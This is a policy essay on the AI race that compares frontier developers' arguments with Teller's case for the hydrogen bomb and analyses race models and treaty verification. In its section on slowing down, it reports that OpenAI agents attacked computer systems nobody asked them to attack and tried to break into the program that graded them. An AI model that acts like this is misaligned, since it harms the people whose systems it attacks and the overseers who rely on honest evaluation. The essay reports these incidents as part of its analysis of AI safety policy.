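Anthropic's new policy separated what the company would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains this as a collective action problem, in which each developer does better by carrying on although all would do better by holding back together. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said it could not commit to following its own recommendations for the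 industry unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who said the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A promise to pause is likewise most useful when the company would rather not keep it.

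Some people doubt that Anthropic ever promised to pause alone. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, one commenter argued that early writing about if-then commitments had relied mainly on government action and had discussed escape clauses. Another pointed to a plain statement that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be strange if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic's account supports the second reading, since it describes the previous policy as committing the company to reduce the risk from its models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

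Anthropic reasonably argues that a pause could make things worse if it hands the lead to careless developers. But it concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before rivals had forced it to choose, and when keeping the promise had proved manageable.

The restraint that remains in the policy is conditional. Under its "competitor-contingent commitments", Anthropic aims to keep to its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Hassabis gave a similar answer about a pause at Davos, but Anthropic has put its version into a published policy. Anthropic decides for itself whether the condition holds, as OpenAI does with its promise to stop and assist. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the frontier developers and judge whether each has made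 an adequate case for safety.

### Slowing down

By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, which he had seemed to rule out in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," though he added that progress would still seem fast. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

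He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first of these steps without waiting for others.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when many researchers called for one. He wrote that the question was always what people would do with the extra time, and that trying to solve alignment with the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

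This is a good argument about when delay is most valuable, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for building frontier models. The company had said in March 2023 that safety researchers needed the largest models. If researchers could learn so little about the real dangers from those models, they could have worked behind the frontier, with less risk of speeding up the field. Anthropic can reply that its staff developed methods on the early models that they now use on the dangerous ones. That is probably true of some methods, and if so, the early models were more useful than Amodei's comparison to bacteria implies.

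The second essay, published on 30 November, went beyond proposals and announced a delay. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. One aim was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and other projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

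After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The rule is an experiment, and Amodei called it a small first step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, writes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### What the delay concedes

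Amodei still writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons all concern why a pause is undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. As in Altman's 2023 essay, the forecast that AI will be built anyway has become less important than the judgement that it is worth building.

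The delay nonetheless weakens the forecast. It shows that a leading developer can hold back alone for a time without dropping out of the race. "If we slow down, others will go ahead" then becomes an argument only about how long to wait. OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September, so two of the leading companies slowed down within a few months of each other without a formal agreement. In January Amodei had not treated that as a serious possibility.

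How much American companies can slow down depends on the size of their lead. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic used up half of it, although the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Amodei also says the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the American companies slowed down together, as he wants, the lead over China would matter most, and Anthropic's delay has used little of it.

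StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public claim would be dangerous to fake, because somebody inside would expose it. The embedded evaluators could answer the question better than either commenter, because they have access to what the computers were doing.

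Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks that even a genuine delay of this kind is far too little. He earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the lower speed should have been 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that getting from the start of runaway self-improvement to a critical level of capability would take six more generations of Claude. At 14 days for each generation, the rule would add 84 days.

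Häggström wants the car to stop. Amodei replies that he believes safe AI is possible, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which Anthropic's three scenarios were supposed to help settle. Amodei's promise to stop is stronger than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it makes no exception for what rivals do. But he makes it in brackets in an essay, and he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

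Among the commenters on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gave the clearest defence of going on. Suppose AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it quickly and only 60% if another company does it. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building the system that matters most. The overall chance of success is then about 67% with Anthropic in the race (a third of 80% plus two-thirds of 60%) and 60% without it. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers the chance of success by more than those seven points, the company should leave. Anthropic has never published an estimate of that effect.

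### Leading in order to persuade

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. He asks recruits who accept a job because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He insists that the strategy doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he acknowledges that it works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

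In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing others into both. That is a poor exchange if, as he thinks, Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. He adds that Amodei himself says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading. Amodei's case for leading depends on how much persuasive force Anthropic would lose by staying a little behind, and Amodei has not explained how much that is.

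Critics also complain that Anthropic gives no account of its incentives. In 2023 it wrote that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy AI, and that its belief in rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development". It did not discuss how investors or revenue might affect its judgement of which scenario it was in. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and describe that success as central to its mission. This may be correct, but a company that holds this view can present almost any profitable decision as a contribution to safety.

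Amodei has partly answered the complaint. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him in January, after a passage on authoritarian governments, saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He added that this was somewhat awkward for a chief executive to say. In November he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

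The November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), which makes outsiders' doubts understandable. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% the morning the essay came out. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not see the training delay as a great sacrifice.

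Outside checks are a better answer than a list of sacrifices, because they do not require anyone to trust the company. Amodei wants a federal law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress passed it, Anthropic's managers would have less power to act on their incentives, whatever those were.

The other complaint concerns a promise that Anthropic may not have made. Some people who followed the company in its early years say its leaders gave them the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2023 essay contains no such promise. It says that Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. It also warns against leaving safety researchers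 far behind the frontier. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic meant to stay close behind the leaders, especially after it held back the first Claude, but the company had not committed to this.

Outsiders have no record of the private conversations, so they can't say whether Anthropic broke its word. But it has certainly changed its position. It once waited for the public state of the art to catch up, and it has now written a 14-day rule for each of its models that "advances the frontier of capabilities".

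## Where do the AI developers' arguments match Teller's, and where do they part?

| | Rival they feared | Grounds for the forecast | What being first would gain | Why their hands were better | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teller, 1945–1950 | No named country in 1945, the Soviet Union by 1949 | The weapon looked possible, and Soviet physicists had built an atomic bomb | Safety from a "hopeless" military position | He took it for granted | President Truman, after a secret debate |
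| DeepMind, 2010 | Other AGI groups, and later its own buyer, Google | Legg expected cheap computing and brain research to bring many groups close to AGI; Hassabis argued mainly from the benefits | Time to slow down before AGI and make it safe | Scientists who took the danger seriously | The founders, then Google |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google, especially DeepMind | Altman's bare assertion, and by 2023 falling costs and more builders | Keeping AGI out of one company's control | A nonprofit would hold it for everyone | The founders and a board they chose |
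| Anthropic, 2021 | Less careful companies and authoritarian states | Scaling laws, rising spending and commercial value | Influence over other developers, and a margin over China in which to be careful | Skill and interest in alignment | The founders and managers, who now ask for laws |

Teller, Altman and Amodei all believed that the technology would be built even if they refused to build it. Amodei's argument is closest to Teller's when he writes about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a lead in AI would put projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party in a position "to militarily dominate democracies". Teller and Amodei each name one hostile state and treat its lead as close to defeat. OpenAI's founders, in 2015, instead feared Google, where one of them had worked.

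### Can anyone stop it?

Teller had to infer a secret project from a single atomic test, whereas the AI developers extrapolate from trends that outsiders can check. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them and that powerful AI was likely if they held for another year or two.

Scaling laws are much better evidence than Teller had, but they support a smaller claim. They do not predict whether people will go on paying for the computing power, so the developers add a forecast of commercial demand. Stalin did not need customers to build a hydrogen bomb, but AI companies need customers, investors, electricity and chips, and governments can influence all of these. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulations shape what the market rewards.

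Demand for a technology does not guarantee that people will build it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or moral objection. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Biologists who first learned to recombine DNA organised a moratorium and then agreed on rules for their experiments. Countries hardly pursue human cloning or the genetic alteration of babies, although these might make them more competitive, and they have not explicitly coordinated this restraint. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

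Her cases are good evidence that profit alone does not make a technology unstoppable, but weaker evidence that governments could stop AI. Caution slowed many of these technologies without ending them, and few of them promised a country military power over its rivals. Nuclear weapons did, and treaties and pressure have limited their spread to nine states without preventing it. AI companies also have very large revenues to defend, which cloning laboratories never had.

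Grace argues more convincingly that a machine that would destroy its makers is worthless to them, so nobody has an economic reason to build one knowingly. The pressure to build comes from people who believe they can control the result, or who expect any disaster to come long after the rewards. Good evidence that alignment is very hard could therefore reduce that pressure, even if the technology became cheaper every year.

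AI also has a physical bottleneck that the hydrogen bomb lacked. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make the necessary chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. A few governments could therefore halt AI chip production. In 1949 the United States could withhold little that the Soviet Union needed for its hydrogen bomb.

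Governments can also act quickly when they want to. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recalls that in June the United States government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. But taking finished models off sale is much easier than stopping companies from training new ones, and no American order can stop training in China.

That is the developers' main answer. In September Amodei argued that companies in democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed. Even people who want a halt accept that America would gain little by stopping alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese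 company caught up. If China stopped too, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, whereas Amodei concludes that America has to stay ahead.

But Amodei's own policy of denying chips to autocracies counts against the claim that nobody can stop the technology. In January he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If a few countries can hold China back by withholding chips, they could also hold back their own companies. Amodei can reply that these governments don't want to, and that China would keep trying to make its own chips. Both points may well be true, but they are predictions about what governments will choose, and Amodei is trying to influence some of those choices.

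Amodei's chip controls may also gain time now but make a verified halt harder in ten years. A government that America is trying to deny chips to has less reason to trust American inspectors, and more reason to build factories that nobody else can watch. Amodei hopes that countries will want to join a coalition of democracies for its benefits, but the Chinese government seems unlikely to accept terms that its rivals wrote.

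### What would second place cost?

A country can survive being second to build a hydrogen bomb if it keeps enough weapons to strike back. The General Advisory Committee thought America's fission bombs would be enough. The greater danger was a surprise attack that destroyed those bombs. Galison and Bernstein quote a wartime committee that warned in December 1944 that hydrogen bombs might let an enemy take decisive action in a single day, before declaring war. This was a reason to protect American forces, which the country could do without building the hydrogen bomb first.

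Amodei argues that the runner-up in AI could be much worse off. In June he compared a country three years behind with medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. More swords would not have deterred the Marines. If AI gives its owner that kind of advantage, a country that builds its own system years later will not be able to deter the first, and being first matters more with AI than it did with the bomb.

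A real lead might not be that large, since Amodei himself estimates that the current American one is rarely more than a year. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would lead in, and for how long, and points out that AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories and engineers. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the military danger more than he demonstrates it.

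If both governments believed Amodei's comparison, the race would become more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A country that expects to lose for good has a reason to attack while it still can, whereas one that expects to catch up within a few years can wait, as the Soviet Union did after the Mike test.

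All this assumes that AI obeys its owner. Bauschard objects that Amodei assumes this when writing about China, although Amodei warns in the same essay that people could lose control of AI. Amodei also wrote there that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". But after describing the July attack by OpenAI's agents, he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The American companies may still be more careful than their Chinese rivals, but these incidents are evidence that they are not careful enough.

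Deterrence works on leaders who fear retaliation, but it would not protect anyone from an AI that its makers cannot control. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, observes that one side can win an ordinary arms race, while the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Scher and colleagues hold that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If they are right, a careful country that comes second cannot protect itself by finishing its own system, and one that comes first is safe only if it has already solved alignment.

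Teller had to show that the Super would work, but not that it could be controlled, because a working bomb would be under American command. An AI developer has to finish early and also know how to control what it builds, and hurrying leaves less time to learn how.

The value of a lead therefore depends on how long alignment takes. Amodei speaks of an extra year or two, but Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. On Amodei's figures, the American lead over China is barely long enough to cover the time he wants, and using all of it would leave the two countries level. On Lifland's estimate, the lead is far too short. Either way, the Americans need something more, which could be slower Chinese progress, as Amodei hopes chip controls will bring, or an agreement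 with Beijing.

### Who made the decision?

Teller wanted the government to build the hydrogen bomb, and the government could have refused. Truman decided after a secret debate, and Galison and Bernstein report that many scientists lamented the lack of public discussion. But the bomb's advocates still had to persuade Truman, who answered to voters and would not be building it himself.

The founders of the AI companies had to persuade only investors and recruits, and needed no public body's permission to start. Companies normally start this way, and it usually does no harm. But several of these founders thought AI might cause a catastrophe for everyone, which is a strong reason to seek the consent of people outside the company. Scher and colleagues warn that, on the present course, one to ten people could control a superintelligence.

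An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. A poll can't settle how fast AI should advance, since most people have no way to compare the risks, but this result makes it hard for the companies to claim that the public has approved their pace.

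The developers can reply that they have asked for regulation. Altman promised in his first email to Musk that the project would support all regulation, and Anthropic's requests have grown more specific. It backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices. In June Amodei went further and proposed rules modelled on those the Federal Aviation Administration applies to aircraft. Independent testers would check the most heavily trained models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block any model that failed. In November he wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous training inside a company as well. That would come close to Truman's power to refuse the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built it.

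Amodei also wrote in June that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, so each needs checks. Teller expressed no such doubt in 1950, when he told physicists to leave the decision to the people's representatives. Amodei has the better argument here, because a government with sole control of AGI could abuse it just as a company could.

However, a company that asks for rules has a large say in what they are. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, recommends "healthy skepticism" because Amodei has so much money at stake. According to Frazier, Amodei wanted governments in January to intervene as surgically as possible and impose the least burden that would do the job. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race in September, when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf does not think the industry should police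 itself, however sincere its leaders are.

So far the government has been an equally large obstacle. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's September proposal on the day he made it, although Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had just spoken against slowing down. The companies were asking the government to enforce a slowdown on everyone, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea at the time. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies agreed to a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."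 Amodei wrote more favorably that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

In 1950 Teller could tell physicists that the proper authority had made the decision. The AI companies asked the government to take over part of their decision, and it mostly declined. Their requests for regulation count in their favour, but they remain responsible for what they build in the meantime, because nobody else has decided that they should build it.

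### A pledge that others could check

Fermi and Rabi expected a full test to expose any country that broke the pledge they proposed. Scher and colleagues propose the fullest modern equivalent of that pledge. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored runs above 10²². The ban would be strict, since developers had already used several times the 10²⁴ limit to train some models that were public in 2025. Nobody could keep more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could go on using existing AI while researchers worked on alignment, possibly for decades.

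To check such an agreement, inspectors would have to watch the chips in declared data centres, track new chips from the factory and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think today's methods are good enough for declared and newly made chips. If inspectors were still unsure about a data centre, they could have its power cut off. Hidden chips are the weak point, because satellites reliably detect only data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, so a country could exceed it 600-fold without satellites necessarily detecting it.

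Other evidence would narrow the gap. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. They consider only whether verification is technically possible, not the legal and political objections to letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

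The task also gets harder with time. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 14 in six. The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues admit is its least attractive feature.

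A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and resident auditors. But developers found about half of the new methods used in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and no known technique could reliably detect computing on that scale. Inspectors have two advantages, which are that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually need more chips, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They could soon lose the second advantage, because AI systems are taking over much of the research and are far easier to copy and hide than people.

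The hydrogen bomb was harder to control in one respect. Fermi and Rabi could hope to detect only the final test, whereas chip factories and large data centres are visible long before anyone finishes a dangerous AI system. But early warning would matter much more for AI. America could have answered a Soviet test by building its own bomb, whereas detecting an uncontrollable AI after training might be too late. An AI agreement would therefore require inspectors inside the other country, not just the outside instruments that Fermi and Rabi could have relied on.

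Whether a treaty holds also depends on how the parties see the danger. A government that broke the Fermi–Rabi pledge would have gained a weapon, but one that secretly built an AI it could not control would endanger itself. If two governments both believed they could not control such an AI, they would have little reason to cheat. A government that thought it had solved alignment while its rival waited would have a strong reason to. Agreement about how hard alignment is might therefore help a treaty as much as satellite monitoring.

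The recent proposals also differ over who should move first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Henry Smyth argued for much the same order in 1949, and Lewis Strauss's objection still applies, since China might read the resumption as a hostile act. Leicht (2026) adds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a country might resume in a worse position than when it paused.

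Amodei proposes to slow down without stopping, keep the export controls and seek an agreement with China as far as possible. This plan is less risky if China refuses, but it gives China less reason to accept, because the offer leaves America ahead. He has described in some detail what American companies should do, but has said far less about what he would offer Beijing. Leicht complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice. Fermi and Rabi's proposal was much clearer, because it named one act that every country would give up.

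In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow had no such hotline in 1950. It could help after an accident, but it would not limit the AI models either country trains.

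## Does the argument survive many commercial rivals?

Until a treaty binds every developer, each company has to judge for itself whether joining the race makes the outcome worse. Altman did not raise that question in his first email to Musk, and Anthropic admitted the risk in 2023 without estimating it. An example with invented numbers shows how much harm a new company could do before staying out would have been better.

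### How much harm can a newcomer do?

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if some other company leads when AI becomes dangerous, and 10% if ours does. Let q be our chance of leading, p the chance that somebody builds the technology if we stay out, and a the extra risk that our entry creates, for instance by making everyone hurry. Suppose somebody is certain to build it if we join.

If we stay out, the risk of disaster is 0.20p. If we join, it is 0.10q + 0.20(1 − q) + a. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

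a < q(0.20 − 0.10) − (1 − p)0.20

A lab that builds the technology to keep it in better hands provides that benefit only in the cases where it actually leads. We then have to subtract the danger it creates in the cases where nobody else would have built the technology.

If p is 1, so that the forecast premise is certainly true, one of two equal companies can add up to 5 percentage points of risk and still do good, while one of five can add only 2. If there is a 10% chance that nobody else would succeed, one of two can add only 3 points, and one of five must add no risk just to break even. Roger Dearnaley's defence of Anthropic, which uses 80% and 60% chances of success, is the same calculation with p set at 1.

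The forecast premise gets stronger as rivals multiply, because more of them would have to fail for it to be wrong. Suppose each rival has a 70% chance (another invented number) of building the technology whatever the others do.

| Companies, including ours | Chance that somebody builds it without us | Our chance of leading | Most risk our entry may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 50% | None (joining adds a point of risk even if a is zero) |
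| 3 | 91% | 33% | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 97% | 25% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 99% | 20% | 1.8 points |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 10% | 1.0 point |

With a single rival, the main danger of joining is that a new company helps create something that might never have existed. Once there are four or five companies, someone will almost certainly build it anyway. Each additional rival adds little to that certainty but further reduces the new company's chance of leading, so the prediction is a poor reason to become the eleventh company. Real rivals watch each other and draw on the same investors, so they are not independent, and the exact number at which the argument is strongest means little.

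### What if the newcomer makes its rivals safer?

The developers' best reply is that a careful company can help without leading. In the Race to the Top, Amodei expects rivals to adopt such a company's safety techniques and copy its practices.

Suppose our presence lowers the risk by r points when a rival leads. The limit on a then rises by (1 − q)r. If r is 4 points and p is 1, the limit rises from 5 points to 7 for one of two companies, and from 2 points to 5.2 for one of five. The reply matters most when there are many companies, because each one will probably not lead and must exert most of its influence through the company that does.

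But r could be negative. If a new competitor makes its rivals cut corners, and this adds 3 points to the risk when they lead, the limit for one of five companies falls below zero. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states a result of this kind. Much therefore depends on whether a careful newcomer makes its rivals more or less careful, which people have tried to answer with models and by looking at what the companies did.

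### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older than OpenAI. It describes n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

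A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s times e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the reduction makes a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and no team can then do better by changing its safety level alone. If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

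With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e falls to one half and µ stays at 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster.

The teams in this model all have the same temperament, and they take risks only because they are competing. Good character can enter the model only through e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. This is awkward for the founders of OpenAI, because Musk dreaded a DeepMind victory, and a founder who thinks a rival's success nearly as bad as a disaster has a high e and a strong reason to skimp on safety. The case for a newcomer is stronger in this model if it does not much mind losing, which is what OpenAI promised when it wrote that it would stop competing with a careful rival and assist it.

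The race is more dangerous in most cases when the teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when e is 1 and µ is 2. With these values, differences in skill matter more than in the first example.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
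| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a smaller lead makes it less careful. Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and they publish test results that let each see roughly how capable the others are.

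Extra teams can, however, reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With e at a half and µ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and a little over 1% for five. Public information can also be safer than private when enmity is low and skill matters little. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that public information is more dangerous than private only when winning is highly decisive. Teams that discover they are far apart can relax, while those that discover they are close may race harder.

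### A race over time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research to accumulate before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

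A lab deciding whether to accept another month's delay counts only its own part of the danger, which is a third if there are three equal labs. But it bears the whole loss from arriving later, including the customers it would lose to rivals. A rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. In Gan's illustration, a month of delay must add 33 times as much safety for one of three racing labs to accept it as it must under a common rule. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

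Gan took the 75% as an input from the AI Futures Project and also chose in advance how fast the three labs race. If it were 25% instead, a common rule would cut the risk to about 4%. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

In the model, two racing labs run a 53% risk of catastrophe, three run 75%, and four or five run 81%. The model treats all labs as equally careful, so the better-hands premise has to be added separately. As a rough check, suppose a newcomer would halve the risk whenever it led. As the third lab, it would bring 75% down to about 63%, which is still worse than the 53% with two labs. As the fourth, it would bring 81% down to about 71%, which is better than the 75% with three. A fourth lab adds less risk than a third because the labs hit a ceiling, at which all their spending outside safety goes to research.

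This is a respectable argument for joining late, since a new lab cannot speed up a race that is already at full speed. It fails if each lab's systems bring their own dangers, because then every extra lab adds risk even if it doesn't speed up the race. It also fails if the newcomer raises money that nobody would otherwise have spent on AI.

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the lab achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. If the lab makes only a small cut, its rivals slow down when the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs, and speed up when it is less. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it has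 to be more than three times what each surviving lab keeps with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five. A small cut is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up when there are many labs.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful that one company's example can influence others. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they too find that more firms make the race riskier, but they expect rivals to slow down if one company can convincingly commit itself to caution. Neither Anthropic's record on pausing nor OpenAI's promise to stop and assist is very convincing.

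Copying safety techniques does help in Gan's model, but racing labs move faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. So r is lower than the techniques alone would suggest. OpenAI's original remedy, open publication, works surprisingly well. If every lab published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

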